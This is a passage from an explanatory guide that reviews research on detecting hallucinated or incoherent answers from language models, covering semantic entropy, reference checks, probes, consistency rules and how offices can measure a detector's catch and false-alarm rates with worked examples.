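Most methods scored between 85 and 96 for spotting wrong solutions and below 40 for recognising correct ones. But 86% of the solutions were wrong, so guessing would score 86 and 14. Prompted GPT-4o scored 94 and 24, and a single mediocre ranking of the solutions could produce both scores. Muhammed and colleagues conclude that current methods can detect bad reasoning but can't validate good reasoning, which seems to overstate how well the methods detect bad reasoning.

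The best of the detectors with extra training on step-by-step maths scored 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision with the detection rate, but flagging every solution would give the same score.

### Turning each claim into questions

The *Nature* method works on claims, which are smaller than sentences:

1. A language model lists the specific factual claims in the text, each as a separate sentence.
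2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer. Its instructions rule out yes-or-no questions and any question that gives away the facts in the claim.
3. The model that wrote the document answers each question three times, as briefly as possible, with the preceding text in view.
4. The software groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes discrete semantic entropy over the four.
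5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

Adding the original claim to the group helps show when the model has interpreted a question quite differently. The grouping rule is looser than the one for short answers. Two answers belong together if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as agreement. If more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software gives that question the maximum score.

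Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on short biographies written by GPT-4. They chose 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage. The researchers labelled all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found 45 wrong.

Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two alternatives. One was to ask GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other was a version of P(True), in which GPT-4 saw the newly sampled answers and judged the original answer ten times. The share of "yes" replies was the score.

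The researchers also discarded the most suspect claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy did best until 20% of the claims were gone, after which P(True) did slightly better. But 20% was only 30 of the 150 claims, and 45 were wrong, so an office that wanted to remove most of the errors would have to discard more than that. With so few claims, P(True)'s small advantage could easily be chance, and the test used only a 2023 version of GPT-4.

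The method is slow. Six questions with three answers each come to 18 new answers per claim, or 720 for a briefing with forty claims.

### Four claims, worked through

Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary expert witness: "Ingrid Solheim is a hydrologist born in 1951. She took her doctorate at Uppsala and later chaired the national flood inquiry." Two of the four claims are wrong, the birth year and the university. The check might go as follows, with two questions per claim instead of six.

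| Claim | Correct? | First question and new answers | Second question and new answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a hydrologist | Yes | Profession? Hydrologist, three times (0) | Subject? Hydrology, three times (0) | 0 |
| Born in 1951 | No | Year of birth? 1951, 1948, 1953 (1.04) | Decade of birth? 1950s, 1950s, 1940s (0.56) | 0.80 |
| Doctorate at Uppsala | No | University? Uppsala, three times (0) | City where she trained? Uppsala, three times (0) | 0 |
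| Chaired the flood inquiry | Yes | Which inquiry did she lead? The flood inquiry, three times (0) | What did she do later? Wrote a textbook, retired, advised a power company (1.39) | 0.69 |

The numbers in brackets are entropies in nats over the three answers and the original claim. A threshold of 0.75 flags only the birth year. A threshold of 0.5 also flags the inquiry, a false alarm caused by a vague question. Farquhar and colleagues found that writing well-aimed questions was the hardest step and the main source of errors. They used six questions partly because a single batch of three sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim. The false claim about Uppsala scores the same as the true one about her profession. Better questions would not expose it, because it is a self-consistent error.

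Suppose SelfCheckGPT instead draws four new passages and prompts a model to compare them with the original. Only one passage gives 1951 as the birth year, so the first sentence scores 0.75. All four name Uppsala but only one mentions the inquiry, so the second sentence also scores 0.75. Both sentences do contain an error, but the second sentence's score comes entirely from its true half. A clerk who noticed that the passages disagreed about the inquiry would look it up, find that it was real, and might clear the sentence with the wrong university still in it. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that a single sentence can mix true and false information.

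### Fabricated references

References are unusually convenient to test because a title stays fixed and a real work has definite authors. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing labels on at least 99. GPT-4 fabricated 47% of its titles, ChatGPT fabricated 60%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the worst of the six, fabricated 77%.

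The researchers then tested each title with direct and indirect questions. For the direct question, they asked the model ten times whether the work exists and counted the "yes" replies. For the indirect question, they asked it in three separate sessions who wrote the work, then had it estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. For a survey of communication complexity, the model named Mark Braverman and three others in one session and Ran Gelles and two others in another, so the overlap was zero. The idea comes from police interviewing, where asking witnesses open questions separately reveals more than asking them all to confirm the same detail.

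For GPT-4, the indirect questions reached an AUROC of 0.88 and the best direct question reached 0.89. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2, the indirect questions did better than the direct ones. Averaging both kinds gave the best result for every model, but none of the checks worked well on GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models.

The failures mostly involved titles that resemble real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it in all three sessions to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. A model can also make the opposite mistake, citing a real paper but failing to name its authors.

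This test starts from the title, so a reader could apply it to a finished reference list like the one in the South African policy without knowing what request produced it. But Agrawal and colleagues tested each model only on titles it had generated, and we don't know which tool the policy's drafters used. The test is also of little use when a search is possible. At 2023 prices, running all the questions through GPT-4 cost about 7 cents per title, while a Bing query cost 2.5 cents, and the researchers say that consulting a publication index would be more accurate. Their result is more useful as evidence about claims that are harder to look up.

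### Marking the doubtful words

A flagged claim can be awkward to find in the document because the splitting step rewrites the text. Some researchers therefore score the original words instead.

Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025), in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, looked for hallucinated tokens by comparing an answer with alternative answers. Their software matches each token with the most similar token in every alternative answer, takes the median similarity, and marks the token as hallucinated if the median is below a threshold. They entered the method in a competition to mark hallucinated spans in 14 languages. The competition scored overlap by dividing the number of characters marked by both the system and the human annotators by the number marked by either.

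| Method | Ten languages with practice data | Four languages without |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the whole answer | 37.5% | 26.9% |
| Compare with the same model's samples | 40.9% | 28.1% |
| Compare with GPT-4o mini's answers | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| Ask GPT-4o mini to mark the errors, in two steps | 51.7% | 49.9% |

Comparing a model with itself was barely better than marking everything. The sampling temperature may partly explain this, since Wastl and colleagues copied the competition's settings, which included temperatures of only 0.1 to 0.3. Self-comparison did better on models with more than 8 billion parameters, where it usually beat prompting GPT-4o mini, but it needed a threshold tuned to each model. In *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025) adapted SelfCheckGPT to the same competition by adding outside knowledge and reported an average overlap of 53%. Scores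 near 100% are unrealistic because the human annotators often disagreed about which words to mark.

A probe can flag possible fabrications as the model writes, without any further samples. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise fabricated names, dates and citations. For training examples, they had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date or citation in thousands of long answers and label it as supported or not. The probe turns the model's activations at each token into a probability of fabrication. An item's score is the highest probability among its tokens, because only part of the item may be wrong, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002".

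On long answers by Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the probe caught 72% of the fabricated items and semantic entropy caught 39%. In a report with 100 names and dates, ten of them invented, the probe would catch about seven of the invented ones and wrongly flag about nine of the real ones.

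Errors in the labels limit how far these figures can be trusted. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged items. The same procedure labelled both the training and the test answers, so some of the probes' lead over semantic entropy, which isn't trained on the labels, could come from learning the procedure's systematic errors. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes not yet reliable enough for high-stakes use.

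They chose names and dates over whole claims because a name has a clear beginning and end, while a claim can be assessed only once the sentence is complete. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same choice for the same reason, but uses a small neural network instead of the simpler linear probe. As a result of this choice, such probes can miss errors in how real things relate. For example, "Hillier wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis*" credits a real author with someone else's book, but neither name is fabricated.

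### What gets lost between the document and the claims

Splitting can also lose the relations between claims. "The court dismissed the appeal because the notice was late" reports two events and gives one as the reason for the other. If the list of claims has only "the court dismissed the appeal" and "the notice was late", both may pass even if the court gave a different reason. Conditions can be lost in the same way. "Do not prescribe this drug unless kidney function is normal" can become dangerous or needlessly strict advice, depending on which half the splitter drops. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with every split in their biographies, but the biographies averaged about 440 characters and consisted of simple facts about one person. A judgment or a discharge letter is much harder to split, so an office should read a batch of splits from its own documents before trusting them.

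Claims also lose their context when the document is split. "She was suspended in 2019" is impossible to check without knowing who "she" is and what she was suspended from. The *Nature* method deals with this by showing the model the preceding text when it writes and answers the questions. But if the second sentence of a report gives the wrong hospital, that error will be in the prompt when the model answers questions about the fifth sentence, and its answers may agree with one another because they all rely on the same mistake. Writing the name and setting into each claim would avoid this, although the splitter might then copy an error into several claims.

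None of these methods detects omissions, because they check only the claims that the document contains. If a summary of a patient's file leaves out a penicillin allergy, every claim in it can still be true and every score low. It would help a little if software listed the claims that appear in most of the fresh samples and looked for any missing from the document, but the samples come from the same model and may leave out the allergy too. The safer check is to list what the summary must contain, such as allergies, current medicines and pending tests, and compare the summary with the file on each item.

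## Testing coherence with reworded and related questions

In the invented example above, the model named Uppsala every time it was asked where Ingrid Solheim took her doctorate, so repeating the question could not expose the error. Coherence scoring varies the questions instead and measures how well the answers fit together. It takes three forms:

- Rewording puts the same question in other words. The answer should stay the same.
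- Related questions ask about different things that constrain each other. A woman born in 1951 cannot have taken a doctorate in 1960.
- Reasoning checks compare an answer with the reasoning the model wrote for it, and compare that reasoning across samples.

### The same question in other words

A model can answer one wording of a question wrongly and another correctly, because each wording leads to different token probabilities. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered no, on the grounds that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13, and answered no again when they repeated the question. It correctly answered yes to three rewordings, such as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?"

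SAC3 turns this into a score:

1. Ask a model for several questions that mean the same as the original. The experiments used ten.
2. Ask whether each new question really is equivalent, and drop any that isn't.
3. Have the model under test answer each remaining question.
4. Compare each new question and answer with the original question and answer. If the two pairs are equivalent, count 0, and otherwise 1.
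5. Average the results. A high score suggests a hallucination.

Step 4 compares whole question-and-answer pairs because the answers alone can be misleading. For example, answering "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" makes the same claim as answering "yes" to "Does 3691 have any other factors?" In the prime number example, the answers to all three rewordings conflict with the original answer, so the score is 1, while repeating the original question gives a score of 0. The full method also asks a second model the questions.

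The table compares ten samples of the original question with one answer to each of ten rewordings, all from GPT-3.5. The figures are AUROC.

| Test | Same question | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The top two rows make the method look better than it is. Every number in the first test was prime, and the correct answer to every senator question was no, so a rewording that merely pushed the model towards the usual answer would have made it appear to know the answer. The researchers also wrote the wrong answers for those two tests. In the other two tests, GPT-3.5 produced the answers and people marked them, and the gain was about seven points.

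Testing a question with ten rewordings takes about 31 model calls: one to write the rewordings, ten to check them, ten to answer them and ten to compare the results. Zhang and colleagues found that the gains faded after five rewordings and suggest using two to four in practice; three would take ten calls.

### How often the prompt changes the answer

Rewording can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often answers change when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They tested 16 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using between 10 and 50 versions of each question. For most benchmarks, they reordered the answer options or varied the worked examples before the question. They used paraphrasing software for the one benchmark that had neither.

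Answers to individual questions changed between versions, even though overall accuracy barely did. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity and measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of questions on which at least two versions get different answers. Self-consistency, which they define across prompts rather than across samples, is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of one question get the same answer. If 18 of 20 versions get answer A and two get B, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. They count a question as stable at 0.8 or above, so a 17-to-3 split, which gives about 0.75, is unstable.

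| Model | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Ambiguity on TruthfulQA | Accuracy on Med-HALT | Ambiguity on Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 33% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 39% | 17% | 35% | 31% |

The two models look equally good on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, but reordering the options changed the older model's answer on 61% of the questions and the newer model's on only 31%. Ambiguity is a strict measure because a question counts as ambiguous if the answer differs in just one of its 20 versions. Ambiguity also tends to rise with the number of versions. TruthfulQA had 50 versions per question and Med-HALT had 20, so the gap between the benchmarks is probably larger than it looks.

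One Med-HALT question describes a pregnant woman with fever and joint pain, and a test for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 chose different drugs when the options were reordered. The Instruct version chose tetracycline every time, although tetracycline has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was available. A standard benchmark scores both as the same mistake, but the difference matters to a hospital because reordering the options would show that the first model is unreliable and make the second look reliable.

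Ganesh and colleagues therefore sort answers into three groups, as stable and correct, stable and wrong, or unstable. The unstable group includes answers that were right on the standard prompt, which seems fair, since a doctor can't rely on an answer that depends on the order of a list. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, most errors were stable. Llama 3 Instruct kept naming Rosa Parks as the first person to refuse to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, though Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. On Med-HALT, far more answers were unstable, often because the models switched between numbers.

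The researchers then looked at what four common detectors respond to. For each model, they averaged a detector's scores over correct answers and over wrong ones, and tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. They did the same for stable and unstable answers. The table gives the p-value for correctness, then for stability. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one, so a low value means the detector's scores reliably differ between the two groups.

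| Detector | TruthfulQA | Wiki-FACTOR | Med-HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.899, <0.001 | 0.039, <0.001 | <0.001, <0.001 |
| Entropy over the answer options | 0.063, <0.001 | <0.001, <0.001 | 0.404, <0.001 |
| Surprisal | 0.782, 0.025 | 0.231, 0.003 | 0.003, 0.008 |
| SelfCheck | 0.065, <0.001 | 0.001, 0.058 | 0.003, <0.001 |

At the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, the detectors separated stable from unstable answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but correct from wrong answers in only six. None of the four separated correct from wrong answers on TruthfulQA, where most errors are stable. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that such techniques detect consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong given the six successes, and p-values don't show how large the differences were. The results support the weaker claim that these detectors track consistency more closely than correctness.

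The test also leaves out methods that draw new samples. Its "SelfCheck" method is named after SelfCheckGPT, but it only asks the model whether the chosen answer is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. The test doesn't include semantic entropy either, but that score is based entirely on agreement, so it would hardly depend less on consistency.

Supplying Wikipedia passages reduced errors overall, but many errors that had been stable across rewordings became unstable because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. The study used only multiple-choice questions and models released no later than 2024, and nobody checked that the software's paraphrases kept the questions' meaning.

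### Probability rules

Answers to two questions can conflict even when the questions differ in meaning. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the general principle that if questions are related in some way, their true answers must be related in a matching way. A check can then look for that relation in the model's answers. This needs no answer key, so it is useful for questions nobody can answer yet, such as whether an appeal will succeed.

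When the answers to related questions are probabilities, they should follow the rules of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested ten of these rules. The last column of the table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, broke each rule on questions from prediction markets.

| Rule | What must hold | Broken |
|---|---|---|
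| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 60% |
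| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% |

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that an appeal will succeed and, in a separate session, 0.5 that it will not. The two should add up to 1 but add up to 1.2. Now suppose a bookmaker uses these probabilities as prices, and will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the appeal succeeds for 70 cents and one that pays $1 if it does not for 50 cents. A customer could sell the bookmaker both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one would pay out, so the customer would owe $1 and keep 20 cents whatever the court decided.

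Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit of this kind, in a version based on logarithms. With p for the event and q for its negation, the formula is:

V = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

For 0.7 and 0.5, the square roots are 0.592 and 0.387, and V is 0.043. The researchers count a V of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the value for 0.5 and 0.6. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.11 also add up to 1.1, but their V is 0.057. This strictness is useful in a clinic, where the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk can decide the treatment.

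The same calculation produces a repaired pair, 0.60 and 0.40, but doesn't show that this pair is right. The correct probability of success might be 0.7, in which case only the second answer was wrong, or 0.5, in which case only the first was. It might also be 0.1, in which case both were wrong.

The two questions must be exact opposites for the rule to apply. "Will the court dismiss the appeal?" is not the opposite of "Will the appeal succeed?", because the parties may settle.

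### Forecasts, chess positions and bail

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong, so the violation in the appeal example would be just below the threshold.

| Check | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 53% | 11% |
| Paraphrase | 31% | 13% |
| Steady change over time | 42% | 16% |
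| Bayes' rule | 69% | 59% |

The third check used quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record. GPT-4 was hardly better than its predecessor at following Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. When GPT-4 was told to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 11% to 3%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 13% to 17%. A model can apparently improve on one rule without becoming more coherent in general.

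Similar checks have exposed inconsistencies in systems whose individual decisions are hard for people to judge. Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human, yet rotating or mirroring a position, which should change nothing, shifted its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. Failures on that scale were very rare. When GPT-3.5 made bail decisions from criminal records, in 78 of 1,560 cases (5%) it refused bail to a suspect but granted it when the record was made worse. In a smaller model that predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation, paraphrasing the fact that mattered most to the prediction reversed half of the "no violation" results.

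Later models still break the rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could read news articles. Its mean squared error on negation pairs was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 0.22. However, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models it tested correctly handled forecasts in which one outcome excluded or included another. The results may differ because the questions were presented differently. A model that sees related questions together can adjust one answer to fit another, so a coherence check should use a separate session for each question.

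Results also depend on how strict the test is. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no model met four coherence conditions at once on more than 0.206% of the pairs tested in any domain. But the study allowed an error of only one part in a hundred million, a standard that even a careful human forecaster would fail. An office needs a looser tolerance, such as the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues use, or it will flag nearly everything.

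### Comparing the reasoning as well as the answers

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing only the answers misses errors in these models, because samples can reach the same answer through incompatible reasoning.

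Researchers asked a model in which city a multinational company founded by Robert Smith has its headquarters. Three of four outputs said New York, but each based this on a different company, namely Smith Barney, "Smith & Nance" and the advertising firm Ogilvy. The fourth named an insurance company in Washington. The researchers labelled the main answer a hallucination. The entropy is 0.56 nats across the four cities given and 1.39 nats, the maximum for four samples, across the four companies.

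Their method, RACE, draws one main output and five further samples. Because traces are full of false starts, a small model first extracts the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four scores:

- Reasoning consistency is the estimated probability that steps in the main trace contradict the other traces. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
- Answer uncertainty is a variant of semantic entropy called SINdex, which also takes account of how similar the answers within each group are.
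- Reasoning-answer alignment measures how well the main reasoning predicts the sampled answers.
- Internal coherence is the share of names in the full trace that the extracted steps leave out. If a trace mentions eight companies and people but only two survive extraction, the score is 0.75, which suggests a lot of speculation.

The table gives the average AUROC over seven reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. SelfCheckGPT and SINdex used only the answers.

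| Dataset | SelfCheckGPT | SINdex | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| SQuAD | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

RACE had the best score in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over SINdex averaged only three to five points, so the answers alone evidently provide most of the signal. When the researchers tried RACE on an ordinary model that answered without reasoning, it beat the best competing method by only about a point on three datasets and lost on the fourth. This supports their view that the gain comes from the reasoning traces.

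Extraction was essential, because comparing the raw traces was often little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.71. In a further test of five models on HotpotQA, comparing the extracted steps scored 0.75 to 0.80, slightly higher than comparing the answers alone. Internal coherence added almost nothing there and scored only 0.51 to 0.57 by itself, so an office could probably leave it out. In a timing test, sampling and scoring with RACE took 49% longer than producing a single answer, compared with 41% for SINdex.

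The reasoning trace comes from the same model as the answer. If every sample had arrived at the answer New York by way of Smith Barney, both the reasoning and the answers would have agreed, and RACE would probably not have flagged the error.

### From coherence to truth

If a model's answers contradict one another, at least one of them must be false. This is the firmest conclusion that checks of this kind can support, but it doesn't identify the false answer. A majority vote would have done so for 3691, but it isn't reliable in general. The conclusion also depends on how the questions are related. A careless paraphrase can ask about something slightly different, in which case both answers may be true, so somebody should read both questions before acting on the conflict.

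Coherent answers can still be false. If a model is asked about ten unrelated yes-or-no facts and the negation of each, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers obey the negation rule, but only one is entirely true. Probability forecasts have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. That forecaster also passes the consequence check and the three checks for "and" and "or", for a total of seven of the ten checks, without knowing anything about the world.

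Forcing answers to be coherent doesn't reliably make them more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that repaired its own answers, much as the appeal example became 0.60 and 0.40. It became more coherent on the rules used for the repair, but neither its coherence on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Yuan and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Moving GPT-5.1's forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed every violation but lowered the score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation but raised the score by 4.0%. A model trained to weigh the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts lowered the score by 9.3%, but by only 2.7% when it wasn't given that reasoning,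 so most of the gain seems to come from working out why the forecasts conflict.

Still, coherence can be evidence of truth, though not proof. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, those that broke fewer rules tended to have better Brier scores. For the conditional rule, the correlation was 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions, where the more coherent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. The conditional rule may be more informative because answering 50% to everything doesn't satisfy it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts reduced its violations, although nobody had trained it to be consistent.

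These correlations compare whole forecasters, so they could help an office choose between two models, but they don't show that a particular coherent answer is likely to be right. That likelihood depends on how often wrong answers pass the check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and 90% of correct answers pass. If 40% of wrong answers pass, 80 of the 800 passing answers are wrong, so the risk of error falls from 20% to 10% among answers that pass. If the wrong answers are self-consistent errors that pass as often as correct ones, 180 of the 900 passing answers are wrong, and the risk is still 20%.

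Coherence is therefore most informative when a wrong answer would be hard to keep consistent across questions. Asking for Ingrid Solheim's "alma mater" instead of her university will probably produce Uppsala again. Asking who supervised her doctorate might produce a professor who taught only at Lund, which would conflict with the first answer. This check fails if the model has learned a consistent false story in which the supervisor also worked at Uppsala, as can happen with popular misconceptions. It can also fail if developers train the model to pass the checks an office uses, a risk that Paleka and colleagues raise. They suggest generating new checks aimed at the model's weak points, so that it cannot learn a fixed set.

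## Measuring how many errors a detector catches

Most published studies report an AUROC on public question sets, for models that an office may no longer use, but not how often wrong answers pass the detector at a given threshold. An office can measure that rate reliably by running the detector on answers from its own work that people have already marked right or wrong.

### Testing on the office's own cases

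1. Collect answers to real questions from the intended use, written by the same model with the same settings.
2. Have people who know the subject mark each answer right or wrong without seeing the detector's score. Decide beforehand whether a refusal to answer counts as wrong.
3. Divide the answers at random into a calibration part and a test part, keeping all answers about one patient or one case together.
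4. Choose the threshold using the calibration part only.
5. Apply that threshold to the test part once, and report the detection rate and false alarm rate found there.

The two parts are necessary because a threshold chosen for its results on one set of answers partly fits chance features of that set. If a correct answer scores 0.56, raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.57 removes a false alarm without improving the detector.

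How precisely you can measure the detection rate depends on the number of wrong answers in the test set, not on its total size. If a detector catches 35 of 50 wrong answers, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. If it catches 140 of 200, the range narrows to between 63% and 76%. When one answer in ten is wrong, finding 50 wrong answers means checking about 500 answers.

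For step 4, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, give a method that holds the false alarm rate to a chosen limit. It needs only calibration answers that are correct. For each new answer, the software computes

p = (1 + number of calibration answers with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration answers)

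Suppose nine of 199 correct calibration answers score at least as high as the new answer. Then p is 10/200, or 0.05, which means few correct answers look this suspicious. Flagging every answer with a p of 0.10 or less keeps the false alarm rate at about 10%.

Running two detectors and flagging an answer when either one does will produce more false alarms than running one. The method compensates with stricter limits. For two detectors and a 10% false-alarm target, it flags an answer if the smaller p-value is at most 0.033 or the larger is at most 0.067, before a small safety margin is applied. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the detection rate must still be measured on the test part. The guarantee also doesn't hold if new questions differ from the calibration questions.

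### Why an AUROC gives neither rate

Two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave quite differently at any threshold an office would use. Suppose detector A gives 60% of the wrong answers a higher score than any correct answer, and scores the other 40% no differently from correct ones. An agreement score would behave like this if 60% of the errors were confabulations and the rest self-consistent errors. Detector B gives 60% of the correct answers a lower score than any wrong answer, but cannot separate the rest from the wrong ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80.

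| False alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 40% | 76% | 100% |

Detector A is much better for an office that has staff to check only a few flagged answers. An office that must catch every error is better off with B, because B can clear 60% of the correct answers without letting a wrong one through. The AUROC of 0.80 averages the share of errors caught across all false alarm rates, including rates so high that staff would be checking nearly everything by hand.

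### A thousand answers

To work out how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong, an official needs the base rate, the share of all answers that are wrong, as well as the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 70% of the wrong answers and falsely flags 20% of the correct ones. It flags 70 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, so 28% of the 250 flagged answers are wrong. Of the 750 answers it passes, 30, or 4%, are wrong.

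The table repeats the calculation for a model that makes far fewer errors and for one that makes far more.

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 210 | 6.7% | 790 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 250 | 28% | 750 | 4% |
| 500 | 450 | 78% | 550 | 27% |

The detector is the same in all three rows. In the top row, staff check 15 flagged answers for every error they find. Checking at random would take 50 answers per error, so the detector still helps, but people who find nothing 14 times out of 15 may stop looking closely.

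This calculation is shorter with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. With 100 wrong answers in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 9 before the flag and 3.5 to 9 after it, which is a 28% chance that the answer is wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. An office can take both rates from its test and redo the calculation whenever its base rate changes.

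Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these figures. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, this detector classifies 798 answers correctly, an accuracy of about 80%, while a detector that never flags anything would score 98%.

### HalluScan

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers. Four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) each answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions and 50 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Software marked the answers against reference answers.

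| Detector | AUROC on all 600 answers |
|---|---|
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.69 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.64 |
| Entailment from the most relevant passage | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 |
| Judge model | 0.51 |
| Entailment from retrieved evidence | 0.45 |

These numbers are no basis for ranking the detectors. The models got 186 of 200 answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% wrong on Natural Questions and only five wrong on ARC-Challenge. A rule that ignored the answers' content and ranked them only by source, with TruthfulQA as the riskiest and ARC-Challenge as the safest, would have an AUROC of 0.91 on the pooled answers. All six detectors score well below that, so the pooled figures are weak evidence of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones on similar questions.

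The figures for single datasets have a different weakness, in that they can rest on very few correct or wrong answers. Agreement between samples scored 0.93 on ARC-Challenge, but there were only five wrong answers, all from one model. The highest result for any one model was 0.92 on TruthfulQA, where the four models gave only 14 correct answers in total.

Cherif also reversed the scores of the bottom three detectors after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspect. For semantic entropy, Cherif's explanation is that small models repeat the same misconceptions but vary the wording of their correct answers. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x, so without the reversal, the detector that uses retrieved evidence would have had an AUROC of 0.55 on the pooled answers, better than the 0.45 in the table. It is also unclear what the winning detector measured. Cherif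 defines it as the model's rating of its own claims, but elsewhere credits its results to the similarity of sampled responses.

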